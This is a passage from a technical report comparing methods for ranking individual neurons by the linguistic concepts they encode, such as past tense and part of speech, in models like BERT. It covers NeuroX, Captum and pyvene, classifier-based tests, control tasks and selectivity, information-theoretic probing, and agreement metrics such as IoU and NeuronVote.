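For 1,219 past-tense verbs and the 768 neurons of one BERT layer, this factor is 0.44. If the table contains all 12 layers, it falls to 0.06, although the neuron and the words are the same. A smaller variance makes the probe more confident, which can change the neuron it selects next. The user cannot set any of these constants through the function's arguments.

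Documentation does not always describe the settings correctly. NeuroX's description of the Gaussian probe is copied from the linear probe and describes a logistic regression. Its `get_top_neurons_hard_threshold` function is supposed to select neurons whose weight exceeds a given fraction of the largest weight. The code divides the largest weight by the fraction instead of multiplying, so a fraction of 0.5 sets the threshold at twice the largest weight and selects no neurons.

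### Development since 2023

Dalvi and colleagues planned to add attribution methods to NeuroX, but neither the repository's description nor the API reference lists any. The description is partly out of date, though, since it still lists control tasks as planned, while the 2023 paper describes them as available.

Development of NeuroX appears to have stopped soon after the paper. As of May 2025, the last code change recorded by Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source software, was on 4 October 2023. A later snapshot, Ecosyste.ms' *neurox*, shows one new issue and no proposed code changes in the preceding year. The project has not closed, however, and its website invites contributions to the toolkit. The site also lists the group's publications up to 2025, many of them about concepts that models learn without human labels.

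The paper's install command, `pip install neurox`, installs version 1.0.9, the latest release on NeuroX's package page. Ecosyste.ms dates that release to about 2022, before the paper. It probably lacks some of the methods in the table, because the module index in NeuroX's *API Reference* lists only the linear probe and Probeless. Someone who wants the IoU or Gaussian code should install from the repository and record the exact commit. The Gaussian probe also calls `torch.eig`, which PyTorch has since removed, so it needs an old PyTorch version or a small edit.

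### Why attribution needs a different interface

NeuroX's ranking functions take a matrix of activations and a list of labels, whereas an attribution method needs the model, the input text and a function that computes the output of interest, such as a logit difference.

Saving more data lets some methods, but not all, run without the model. If a script saves each neuron's gradient along with its activation, a later function can multiply the two to get gradient times activation. Attribution patching also needs the activations on the counterfactual prompt. But ablation, integrated gradients and Matryoshka attribution require running the model with inputs or activations that did not occur in the original pass, so no file saved beforehand can replace the model.

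The other functions fit attribution no better. Attribution doesn't train a classifier, so `evaluate_probe` has nothing to evaluate. NeuroX's ablation module removes or zeroes columns in the saved activation matrix, which shows how much a probe depends on the corresponding neurons. The 2019 tool's ablation instead changed the model's own computation.

Captum is a PyTorch library of attribution methods that starts from the model. Its terminology is easy to misread. According to Captum's *Neuron Attribution*, `NeuronIntegratedGradients` applies integrated gradients with one neuron's activation as the output, so it scores how much each input feature contributed to that activation. To measure what a neuron contributed to the model's output, Captum instead has layer attribution classes such as `LayerConductance`.

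If the user gives no baseline, `NeuronIntegratedGradients` uses zeros. When the inputs are word vectors, this zero vector corresponds to no word, and the path from it to the real input passes through points that were never inputs to the model during training.

pyvene, which Stanford researchers released in 2024, is a library for interventions. The user specifies a layer, a component and a type of intervention, such as replacing activations with zeros or with those from another prompt. pyvene then runs the model with this change and returns the new output. It can also collect activations for a probe, but it does not rank neurons.

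| Library | Takes | Returns | Leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroX | Activations and labels | An order of neurons | Testing the neurons in the model |
| Captum's layer classes | Model, inputs and target output | A score per neuron for each input | Combining tokens and inputs into one ranking |
| pyvene | Model, inputs and intervention | The changed output | Choosing neurons and calculating their effects |

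Someone who compares Probeless with conductance and then runs an ablation test could use all three libraries, but would have to make sure that "neuron 300 of layer 15" means the same unit in each.

### A proposed interface for both families

The interface below is this report's own proposal, not an existing library. It has one function for all methods:

```python
units = Units(model="Llama-3.1-8B", site="mlp_activation", layer=15)
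data = Dataset("tense.jsonl", split="train")

a = rank("probeless", units, data,
         target=Concept("past", against="present"),
         settings={"standardise": True}, seed=0)

b = rank("gradient_x_activation", units, data,
         target=Output("logit(published) - logit(publishes)",
                       reference="zero", tokens="final"),
         settings={"average": "mean"}, seed=0)
```

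`Units` specifies which neurons the method may rank and where in the model to read them. Each score keeps the neuron's original address, which is easy to lose in a bare activation matrix. For example, if a script keeps only neurons 12, 340 and 700, they become columns 0, 1 and 2, and the ranking uses the new numbers. In a matrix with all of BERT's layers side by side, column 1,000 is dimension 232 of the second layer in the matrix, counting columns and dimensions from zero.

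`Dataset` contains the text, the position of each labelled word, the data split and any counterfactual prompts. Each method declares what it needs from the dataset. Probeless can then use saved activations, while an attribution method runs the model through a library such as NNsight or nnterp.

The target is a concept with its comparison group for probing methods, or an output with its reference activation and token rule for attribution methods. A method should reject the wrong kind of target, not silently ignore it. Otherwise, a user could believe that an attribution method had ranked neurons for past tense in general when it had ranked them for one pair of words.

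`rank` returns one signed score per neuron, because users can rank by absolute value themselves but cannot recover signs that were discarded. The result must also state what the sign means. A positive Probeless score means that the neuron's activation is higher on the concept, while a positive attribution score means that the neuron raised the chosen output. Scores such as IoU and mutual information have no direction, so the result should mark them as unsigned. The Gaussian probe can return the gain in log-likelihood from each neuron it selects. Neurons it never selected should have a missing score, since a zero would suggest a measured gain of zero.

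The result also contains every setting the method used, including defaults the user did not change, along with the seed, the software versions and a fingerprint of the data. Someone with only the result file can then see whether a linear probe had a penalty. The result file could also be converted into the files that attribution benchmarks require.

### What standardisation cannot fix

A common interface can ensure that all methods receive the same words, rank the same units and return comparable files. It also makes baselines easy to add. A random ranking shows how much overlap to expect by chance, and a ranking by variance, which the 2019 tool already offered, uses no labels. If raw Probeless returns nearly the same top neurons as the variance ranking, the concept has had little influence on its result.

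A common interface does not make two methods measure the same thing. Both calls in the example return 14,336 signed numbers, which one line of code can correlate, but a low correlation would not show that either method was wrong.

A comparison can be unfair even when every method uses the same settings. A weight penalty of 0.01 may suit activations with a standard deviation of 1 but be far too strong for activations with a standard deviation of 0.01, where a probe needs weights a hundred times larger to make the same predictions. An interface can record the settings, but someone still has to tune each method on development data, with similar effort for each.

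Shared code can also create spurious agreement between methods. Suppose two methods each give a nonzero score to only 20 of 768 neurons, with no neuron in common, and the interface breaks ties by neuron number. To fill a top-100 set for each method, the interface adds the 80 lowest-numbered neurons with zero scores. Both sets then contain neurons 0 to 79, so they share at least 80 of 100 neurons solely because of the tie-breaking rule, compared with 13 expected by chance. Returning scores instead of an order makes the ties visible.

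Misaligned labels are harder to detect, because they make every method rank neurons for the wrong words and the methods may still agree closely. One test is to label every occurrence of "the" and train a probe on the embeddings, before the layers mix information between words. The probe should be almost perfect, because the embedding identifies the word. If the labels are off by one, it has to predict the label from the neighbouring word and does much worse. This test is better than planting an artificial neuron whose activation equals the label, because the planted values would follow the same misaligned labels and would not reveal the error.

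Running a method from a second codebase helps confirm a result only if that code is independent of the first. NeuroX's Gaussian probe is a modified version of Antverg and Belinkov's code, so an error in the original could appear in both, and the matching results could be mistaken for a successful replication.

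## Testing a ranking with a classifier

If a ranking for past tense is any good, a classifier should recognise past-tense verbs better from the top-ranked neurons than from other neurons. Most studies of individual neurons test their rankings this way:

1. Train a classifier on all the neurons and record its accuracy on held-out words.
2. Rank the neurons using only the training data.
3. Train a new classifier on the top $k$ neurons alone and record its accuracy on the same held-out words.
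4. Repeat with larger values of $k$ and plot accuracy against $k$.

Suppose the curve reaches 94% at $k = 10$ and the classifier with all neurons reaches 95%. Ten neurons then carry nearly everything this kind of classifier can extract. The remaining neurons may still be relevant even though the curve is flat, because they may carry the same information as the first ten. If the curve falls as $k$ increases, the classifier is the cause, since extra neurons cannot remove information.

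Small values of $k$ matter most when comparing rankings. At $k = 768$ every top-k set is the whole BERT layer, so all rankings get the same accuracy, and their accuracies converge well before that. Fan and colleagues test 30 to 100 neurons, and Antverg and Belinkov test up to 150. For one BERT layer, $k$ values of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 would cover the useful range.

Some studies reduce the curve to a single number. Durrani and colleagues added 1% of the neurons at a time until accuracy came within half a point of the full classifier's. For part-of-speech tagging with BERT, they needed 400 of 9,984 neurons, which gave 95.86% accuracy against the full classifier's 96.04%. For CCG supertagging, which labels each word with its syntactic role, they needed 1,500. With a tolerance of two points, the numbers fell to 250 and 698. The number of neurons said to encode syntax therefore depends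 heavily on the tolerance the researcher picks.

### What random neurons achieve

Fan and colleagues ran this test on BERT with an unpenalised linear classifier. The accuracies below are averages over all part-of-speech concepts and all layers. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, since their data are balanced.

| Neurons used ($k$) | L2 probe | L1 probe | Probeless | IoU | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
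| 30 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 70 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

A classifier using 100 random neurons is as accurate as one using the 30 neurons that Probeless ranks highest. It also achieves seven eighths of the improvement over guessing that the L2 ranking's top 100 neurons achieve. An accuracy of 0.92 is therefore weak evidence for a ranking unless it is compared with a random baseline.

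Fan and colleagues take the random result as a sign that the classifier can memorise the task. Redundancy would produce the same result. If many neurons carry part-of-speech information, a random hundred will include plenty of them. The accuracies alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

They also conclude that the test favours probe-based rankings, but the table supports this only weakly. The L1 ranking leads Probeless by one point at 30 and 50 neurons and ties with it at 70 and 100, so most of the evidence comes from the L2 ranking. That ranking may have an unfair advantage because its probe resembles the test classifier, or it may have found better neurons. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing the same rankings with a different kind of classifier.

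### Swapping classifiers and rankings

The usual test evaluates each ranking with the classifier that produced it, so the result reflects both the ranking and the classifier. This can mislead, as the following example with invented accuracies shows. Classifier A produced ranking A, and classifier B produced ranking B.

| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Classifier B | 0.80 | 0.84 |

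Both classifiers do better with ranking B. Ranking A scores higher in the usual test, 0.90 to 0.84, only because the test pairs it with classifier A, which is the better classifier.

Antverg and Belinkov filled in such a table for two multilingual models, M-BERT and XLM-R. They used nine languages: Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. The concepts were 13 grammatical attributes, including tense, number, gender, case and part of speech. Not every language has usable data for every attribute, so they had 52 language-attribute pairs. Testing each pair at layers 2, 7 and 12 gives 156 configurations per model.

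They ranked the neurons in each configuration with a linear probe, the Gaussian probe and Probeless. They used each ranking forwards and backwards and added a random one. They tested these seven rankings with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier, and recorded the accuracy of all 14 combinations for up to 150 neurons.

The results fell into three patterns:

- **Standard.** In almost half of the configurations, every forward ranking beat the random ranking, and the random ranking beat every reversed one. This is what a working test should produce.
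- **Gaussian ahead.** Beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear classifier did with its own forward ranking.
- **Linear ahead.** The Gaussian classifier failed early, and the linear classifier beat it even when the linear classifier had a random or reversed ranking and the Gaussian classifier had its own forward one.

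In the last two patterns, someone comparing accuracies across classifiers could conclude that one method's worst neurons were more informative than another method's best. The accuracies are correct, but the difference between them comes from the classifiers.

Antverg and Belinkov attribute the Gaussian classifier's lead to memorisation. It leads in most part-of-speech configurations, and part-of-speech data contain many function words. A classifier that recognises "the" can label it as a determiner without any general information about determiners. Antverg and Belinkov attribute the Gaussian classifier's failures to its Gaussian assumption. When few informative neurons fit that assumption, accuracy sometimes drops below that of always guessing the most common label.

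They grouped the configurations with K-means, a clustering algorithm that returns as many groups as the user asks for, and they asked for three. The number of patterns is therefore partly their choice. The failures do not depend on the clustering, and most configurations followed the same pattern in XLM-R as in M-BERT.

Comparing rankings within one classifier gives more sensible answers. Each classifier did significantly better with a forward ranking than with a random one, and better with a random ranking than with a reversed one. All three methods therefore tend to put informative neurons near the top. (The significance tests treat the configurations as independent, although three layers share the same words, so the p-values are probably too small.)

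The linear classifier was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when it used few neurons, but its own ranking worked better when it used more. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this to the Gaussian assumption and to the greedy search, which finds good individual neurons but can miss good larger sets. The Probeless ranking usually gave lower accuracy than either.

### Control tasks and selectivity

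The evidence for memorisation comes from control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to measure how much a probe can learn when the labels are unrelated to the concept. A control task keeps the words and the set of labels but gives each distinct word a random label, which stays the same in every context.

| Word | Tense label | Control label |
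|---|---|---|
| published | past | present |
| held | past | past |
| publishes | present | present |
| holds | present | past |

No grammatical rule predicts the control labels, so a classifier has to recognise each word and remember its label, which it can do only for words in the training data. If 80 of 100 test words also occur in training and the two labels are equally common, a classifier that memorises perfectly gets those 80 right and about half of the other 20, so the highest accuracy to expect is about 90%.

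Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Suppose two classifiers get these results on the 100 test words:

| | Tense | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier C | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Classifier D | 88% | 60% | 28 points |

Classifier C is slightly more accurate, but it could have reached 90% just by memorising words. Memorisation could explain much less of classifier D's accuracy. Low selectivity leaves open how a probe reached its accuracy, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes, so it does not prove that classifier C memorised anything.

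Hewitt and Liang found differences of this size in practice. On the first layer of ELMo, an older recurrent language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Dropout, a common way to prevent overfitting, did not help. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered tagging accuracy by only 0.1 points.

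In Antverg and Belinkov's experiment, the linear classifier was more selective than the Gaussian one in every configuration and with every ranking, once the classifiers used enough neurons. This supports their explanation of why the Gaussian classifier could succeed with badly ranked neurons.

Selectivity does not measure the quality of a ranking. Suppose a classifier trained on the top 50 neurons gets 95% on tense and 65% on the control task, while one trained on 50 random neurons gets 80% and 50%. Selectivity is 30 points in both cases, although accuracy on tense is 15 points higher with the top neurons.

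Selectivity also tends to rise when a classifier uses fewer neurons, because it has fewer weights to memorise with. Durrani and colleagues report that selectivity for part of speech in BERT rose from 14.45 with all 9,984 neurons to 31.68 with the selected 400, and they take this as support for their selection. But 400 random neurons might also have lowered the control accuracy, and without that baseline the rise is weak evidence for the ranking.

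*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a model's representations cannot encode a random task. It tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. Judged by selectivity, the gap between those two accuracies, it would be the worst probe in the comparison, but the study's other evidence pointed the opposite way. The objection seems right, at least for labels fixed per word, because activations that identify a word also determine any label attached to it. High control accuracy can therefore come from the neurons as well as from the classifier.

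Hewitt and Liang's results on ELMo fit this. Linear probes were 0.6 points less accurate on the second layer than on the first but 5.4 points more selective, possibly because words are harder to identify from the second layer.

The random labels also have to preserve any shortcut that a classifier could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching with a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. In Llama-3.1-8B, the real probes still beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC, which is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

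The original control task is uninformative if all occurrences of each word are in the same split, because the split already rules out the memorisation the task was meant to detect. No test word occurs in training, so control accuracy stays near chance for every classifier, and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance.

### Measuring information in bits

Accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found an average accuracy of slightly over 65% for Latin, but always guessing the most common label also gives 65%. They prefer mutual information, which was close to zero in this case.

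*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) defines probing as measuring the mutual information between the label $T$ and the activations $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before looking at the activations, which is 1 bit for two equally common labels. $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody knows the true distribution of activations, so researchers estimate a lower bound from the probabilities that a probe gives to the correct labels $c_w$ of $N$ held-out words:

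$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_w \log_2 P(c_w \mid z(w))$$

This bound still depends on the probe. Suppose two probes choose the same label for every word and are right 95% of the time. The first always assigns its chosen label a probability of 95%, and the second always assigns it 99.9%. The bound is 0.71 bits for the first probe and 0.50 bits for the second, which is overconfident, although the neurons and the chosen labels are the same. A comparison in bits therefore needs several probes as much as a comparison of accuracies does.

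Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' estimates fall for larger sets of neurons, so they report the highest estimate reached by any subset of the chosen neurons. This makes sense for estimating how much information is present, but it hides the point at which the probe begins to fail, so the uncorrected curve is worth plotting too.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This includes the bits needed to describe or learn the probe, so memorising many words increases the total. The paper reports that this removes the need to tune a probe for selectivity. But description length still scores the neurons and the probe together.

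### Removing neurons inside the probe

One can train a single probe on all neurons and then set the activations of all but the $k$ top-ranked ones to zero, which avoids training a new classifier for each $k$. Durrani and colleagues did this with 20% of the neurons in BERT.

| Neurons kept | Part of speech | CCG supertagging |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96.04% | 92.16% |
| Top 20% | 90.16% | 75.13% |
| Random 20% | 28.45% | 71.11% |
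| Bottom 20% | 16.86% | 59.13% |

The part-of-speech results measure how much an existing probe relies on its inputs, so they are less decisive than they look beside those from Fan and colleagues' test, where random neurons did well. When Durrani and colleagues trained a new classifier on only the top 4% of neurons, it reached 95.86% accuracy on part of speech, compared with 90.16% for the top 20% without retraining. Most of the loss in the table's second row therefore comes from the probe's old weights rather than missing information. For the same reason, the 28.45% for random neurons may understate what they encode.

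Zeroing can make an uninformative neuron look essential. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on every word, the probe gives it a weight of 2, and an intercept of −10 cancels its contribution. Setting the neuron to zero lowers every word's score by 10, and the probe may then classify every word as negative. If it does, accuracy on balanced data drops to 50%, even though a constant neuron carries no information. Replacing activations with their mean instead of zero avoids this.

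The test also favours the probe's own ranking, because when neurons' activations have similar spread, removing those with the smallest weights changes the probe's output little by construction. The test is useful for checking that a ranking reflects the probe it came from, but it is not a fair way to compare that ranking with one from another method.

*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* reduces the mismatch by training a probe on random subsets of neurons, with the others set to zero, so that its weights must work when neurons are missing. This helps when searching for the best neurons, but testing a finished ranking takes only one new classifier per value of $k$, so there is little reason not to retrain.

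### A procedure for the test

A comparison of several rankings on one layer could run as follows.

1. **Choose at least two different classifiers**, such as a linear and a Gaussian one, and tune each on the development set. Include a ranking that came from neither, such as Probeless.
2. **Test every ranking with every classifier**, retraining for each $k$ where the classifier requires it.
3. **Add random and reversed rankings.** Several random rankings are better than one, because a small random set may contain a top neuron by luck. Reversed rankings are a weaker baseline for the Gaussian method, which can rank near-copies of its top neurons low.
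4. **Run a control task on the same neurons** and report both accuracies along with selectivity. One set of random labels may be unusually easy or hard, so this needs repeating. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses ten shufflings of the labels across three model seeds, with control probes of the same capacity as the real ones.
5. **Compare rankings only within a classifier.** If ranking A beats ranking B with both classifiers, the result probably concerns the rankings. If the order changes with the classifier or with $k$, the report should say so and not average the difference away.

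With three methods, two classifiers and eight values of $k$, this comes to 112 accuracies per concept and layer, plus another 112 for each control task. Linear probes on at most 200 neurons train quickly, so this takes modest compute.

Passing this test is evidence that these classifiers can read more information about the concept from a ranking's top neurons than from random neurons, but not that the model uses those top neurons. In M-BERT, Probeless usually did worse than the other methods on this test, but it did best in most cases when Antverg and Belinkov changed the neurons inside the model.

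## Measuring agreement between methods

The classifier test evaluates each ranking separately. Researchers can also compare rankings by counting the top neurons they share. This requires no further training, but the count is hard to interpret without an estimate of the overlap expected by chance. Even high overlap does not show that the methods are right.

### Shared fraction and IoU

Let $A$ and $B$ be the top-k sets of two methods. The shared fraction is the number of neurons in both sets divided by $k$. IoU divides the same number by the number of neurons in at least one set:

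$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{k} \qquad\qquad J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{s}{2-s}$$

The last step holds because the union of two sets $A$ and $B$ of size $k$ contains $2k - |A \cap B|$ neurons. This IoU compares two sets of neurons, whereas the IoU ranking method compares a neuron's active tokens with a concept's tokens.

If two top-100 sets share 66 neurons, the shared fraction is 66% and the IoU is 66/134, or 0.49. If the IoU is 0.66, the sets share about 80 neurons. An "overlap of 66%" can therefore mean 66 shared neurons or about 80, so a paper has to state which measure it uses.

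Rank correlations such as Kendall's τ use the whole order of the neurons. Kendall's τ is the share of neuron pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It requires both rankings to contain the same neurons, and top-k sets usually don't. If neuron 7 is in only one of two top-50 sets, its position in the other ranking is unknown.

Most methods can rank all 768 neurons of a BERT layer, and comparing these full rankings would solve this problem. But Fan and colleagues keep only the top neurons because most of a full ranking consists of neurons unrelated to the concept, whose order is mostly noise. If two rankings agree perfectly on the first 50 neurons and order the other 718 at random, their expected τ is only 0.13. If two rankings are identical except that one swaps the first 50 neurons with the next 50, their τ is 0.98, although their top-50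 sets share no neurons.

### How much overlap chance produces

If $A$ and $B$ are random sets of 100 neurons from a layer of 768, each neuron in $A$ has a probability of 100/768 of also being in $B$. The expected number of shared neurons is

$$100 \times \frac{100}{768} \approx 13.0$$

Two random sets of 100 neurons, drawn from the same 768, share 13.0 on average. About 95% of such pairs share between 7 and 19, so an overlap of 16 could easily occur by chance. A third random set contains each shared neuron with probability 100/768, so three sets are expected to share $13.0 \times 100/768 \approx 1.7$ neurons.

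The chance level depends on $k$ and on the number of neurons available. The IoU column converts the expected shared fraction.

| Drawn from | $k$ | Neurons in common | Shared fraction | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One BERT-base layer (768) | 10 | 0.13 | 1.3% | 0.007 |
| One BERT-base layer (768) | 30 | 1.2 | 3.9% | 0.020 |
| One BERT-base layer (768) | 50 | 3.3 | 6.5% | 0.034 |
| One BERT-base layer (768) | 100 | 13.0 | 13.0% | 0.070 |
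| MLP neurons of one Llama-3-8B layer (14,336) | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7% | 0.004 |

Two top-100 sets of neurons from a BERT layer would be expected to share 13 neurons by chance, but the same overlap among MLP neurons in a Llama layer is about 19 times the chance level.

Antverg and Belinkov used these chance levels for M-BERT. In all 156 of their configurations, the top-100 sets from the linear probe, the Gaussian probe and Probeless shared more neurons than the 1.7 expected by chance. Chance cannot plausibly explain this result across all 156, even though the configurations are not fully independent. A single configuration would be weak evidence, because three random sets share two or more neurons about half the time. The linear probe and Probeless usually overlapped the most.

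Antverg and Belinkov also compared rankings across languages. The Probeless rankings for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons. The Gaussian rankings rarely agreed across languages, which they consider a possible weakness.

### AvgOverlap and NeuronVote

With six methods there are 15 pairs to compare. Fan and colleagues propose two scores that summarise how well one method agrees with all the others. AvgOverlap is the average IoU between the top-k set $S_m$ of method $m$ and the sets of the other $M-1$ methods:

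$$\text{AvgOverlap}(m) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m' \neq m} J(S_m, S_{m'})$$

NeuronVote combines the other methods' rankings into one. Each method gives $k$ votes to its top neuron, $k-1$ to the next, and so on down to one vote for the last neuron in its top-$k$ set. The $k$ neurons with the most votes form the set $S_{\text{best}}$, and method $m$'s score is $J(S_m, S_{\text{best}})$.

For example, suppose $k = 3$ and three methods vote as follows.

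| Votes | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | neuron 12 | neuron 12 | neuron 55 |
| 2 | neuron 340 | neuron 55 | neuron 12 |
| 1 | neuron 7 | neuron 340 | neuron 81 |

Neuron 12 gets 8 votes, neuron 55 gets 5, neuron 340 gets 3, and the other two get 1 each, so $S_{\text{best}}$ contains 12, 55 and 340. A fourth method whose top neurons are 55, 340 and 200 shares two of these, so its NeuronVote is 2/4 = 0.5. Its AvgOverlap is 0.3, the average of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. NeuronVote tends to be higher because $S_{\text{best}}$ leaves out neurons that only one method chose.

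Fan and colleagues introduced NeuronVote to give a method more credit when the others endorse its first choice than when they endorse its tenth. The formula doesn't do this, because it uses the order of the voters' lists but treats the tested method's own list as a set. In the example, the fourth method would score 0.5 with its three neurons in any order. Averaging over several values of $k$ adds some sensitivity to order, because a method's first choice counts at every $k$ and its fortieth only at the largest.

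The published formula for $S_{\text{best}}$ also contains an error. It sorts the vote totals in ascending order, which puts the neurons with the fewest votes first. In the example, neurons 7 and 81 would enter $S_{\text{best}}$ ahead of neuron 12. An earlier version of Fan and colleagues' paper describes the neuron with the most votes as the most informative. The published results fit that description, because Probeless agrees much better with the combined ranking than with the average single method, which would hardly be possible if the combined ranking consisted of the neurons with the fewest votes. Anyone reimplementing NeuronVote should sort in descending order and compare the output with that of Fan and colleagues' released code.

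### What Fan and colleagues found

Fan and colleagues applied Probeless, the IoU method, the Gaussian probe and the L1, L2 and elastic-net probes to BERT, RoBERTa and the multilingual XLM-R. All three models have 12 layers, each with 768 output dimensions. The concepts were 20 parts of speech, three semantic tags and ten chunking labels, which mark where phrases such as noun phrases begin and continue. Fan and colleagues scored each method against a ranking that combined the other methods' votes, and averaged the results for $k$ = 10, 30 and 50.

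The table gives their averages for parts of speech in BERT, next to the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each method's top 50 neurons. They report no classifier accuracy for the elastic-net and Gaussian rankings.

| Ranking | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote | Classifier accuracy, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 | 0.94 |
| Elastic net (LCA) | 0.258 | 0.514 | – |
| L1 probe | 0.240 | 0.473 | 0.95 |
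| IoU method | 0.156 | 0.365 | 0.93 |
| L2 probe | 0.177 | 0.362 | 0.97 |
| Gaussian probe | 0.086 | 0.169 | – |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.86 |

Which method performs best depends on the test. The L2 ranking gives the classifier its highest accuracy but comes fifth of six on NeuronVote. Probeless leads on NeuronVote but trails both the L1 and L2 rankings on accuracy. These results are compatible because many neurons in BERT carry redundant information, so the L2 probe can choose neurons that predict the concept very well but differ from those the other methods choose.

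According to the paper's abstract, the methods "share over 60% of their rankings" despite their theoretical differences. For BERT, this is true of two of the 15 pairs of methods. LCA overlaps with Probeless by 66% and with the L1 probe by up to 64%. Probeless overlaps with the L1 probe by 55% in the first layer and with the IoU method by at most 30%. The L2 probe overlaps with any other method by at most 29%, and the Gaussian probe has no substantial overlap with any method.

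Fan and colleagues don't state what they divided by to get these percentages, and their formula for the pairwise comparison contains only the intersection. The random ranking's overlap with the other methods was below 3%. Averaged over the three values of $k$, the overlap expected by chance is 3.9% as a shared fraction and 0.020 as an IoU, so the percentages are probably IoUs. If so, LCA and Probeless share about 80% of their top neurons, not 66%, and a 30% overlap means that two methods share 46%.

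An appendix to the paper supports this reading. It reports NeuronVote for different groups of voters, including single voters. With one voter, $S_{\text{best}}$ is that voter's top-k set, so the score is the IoU of the two methods' top-k sets.

| | LCA | L1 probe | IoU method | L2 probe | Gaussian probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.524 | 0.449 | 0.274 | 0.270 | 0.110 |
| LCA | | 0.516 | 0.216 | 0.240 | 0.096 |
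| L1 probe | | | 0.195 | 0.237 | 0.092 |
| IoU method | | | | 0.160 | 0.085 |

Probeless and the IoU method have an IoU of 0.274, which is consistent with a maximum of 30%. Expressed as a shared fraction, their overlap would be 43%, well over that maximum. The three pairs formed by Probeless, LCA and the L1 probe have shared fractions of 69%, 68% and 62%, so the headline fairly describes these three methods but not all six.

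The values in the Probeless row average 0.33, but the published AvgOverlap for Probeless is 0.269. The published average may include the random ranking as a sixth comparison method, which would lower the row's average from 0.33 to 0.27. The appendix may also average over different layers. AvgOverlap scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same set of methods.

Fan and colleagues conclude that Probeless has the highest compatibility across all layers and models. Their main tables cover layers 1, 6 and 12 of each model for each of the three tasks, and Probeless has the highest NeuronVote in 23 of these 27 cases. In the full results for parts of speech, Probeless leads in every layer of RoBERTa and XLM-R, but LCA scores higher than Probeless in nine of BERT's 13 layers (counting the embeddings as a layer), usually by less than 0.03.

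LCA and the L1 probe agree much less with the other methods in the last layer. The table shows NeuronVote for parts of speech in layer 6 and layer 12.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.550 → 0.515 | 0.589 → 0.580 | 0.590 → 0.497 |
| LCA | 0.544 → 0.391 | 0.495 → 0.380 | 0.531 → 0.373 |
| L1 probe | 0.545 → 0.395 | 0.453 → 0.350 | 0.471 → 0.267 |
| L2 probe | 0.405 → 0.360 | 0.491 → 0.510 | 0.446 → 0.455 |

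(The appendix also gives AvgOverlap by layer, but five of the values printed for BERT's last layer are identical to those for XLM-R's, so they are probably a copying error.)

Fan and colleagues suggest that the last layers of RoBERTa and XLM-R contain many highly correlated neurons, which suits the L2 probe. They did not measure the correlations, but the explanation is plausible because an L1 probe chooses arbitrarily among near-identical neurons, so its choice is less likely to match another method's. They also cite the steadier scores of Probeless as support for calling it the most reliable method, but a method that picks a different near-identical neuron has not made a mistake. The scores are also relative. LCA and the L1 probe are each scored partly on agreement with the other, so both scores fall if their lists diverge.

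### Whether agreement is evidence of correctness

Fan and colleagues borrow their approach from voting theory, which information retrieval researchers use to merge the results of several search algorithms. They hypothesise that neurons found by several methods are more informative than others. The argument is partly practical, since there is no ground truth to check rankings against and a classifier test can favour rankings that came from a similar classifier. Information about the concept in the shared neurons would also explain why the L1 probe and Probeless reach an IoU of 0.449, more than 20 times the chance level.

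At a minimum, the scores can expose programming errors. If a script mixed up the numbering of neurons, its ranking would score close to 0.02 however good the method was.

Methods can also agree because they use similar statistics, not only because they detect information about the concept. A strongly penalised L1 probe and Probeless both depend on the difference of means, so they would favour some of the same neurons on almost any data. Fan and colleagues argue that similarity between methods does not bias their scores, because Probeless agrees more with the probes than with the IoU method, which also works from activation statistics. But they are grouping methods by whether they train a classifier, which is a poor guide to which neurons the methods favour.

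Similar methods can raise each other's scores. In the extreme case, if the L2 probe were entered twice, the two copies would have an IoU of 1 with each other, which would raise the probe's AvgOverlap from 0.177 to about 0.3. The probe would then overtake Probeless without any change to its ranking of neurons.

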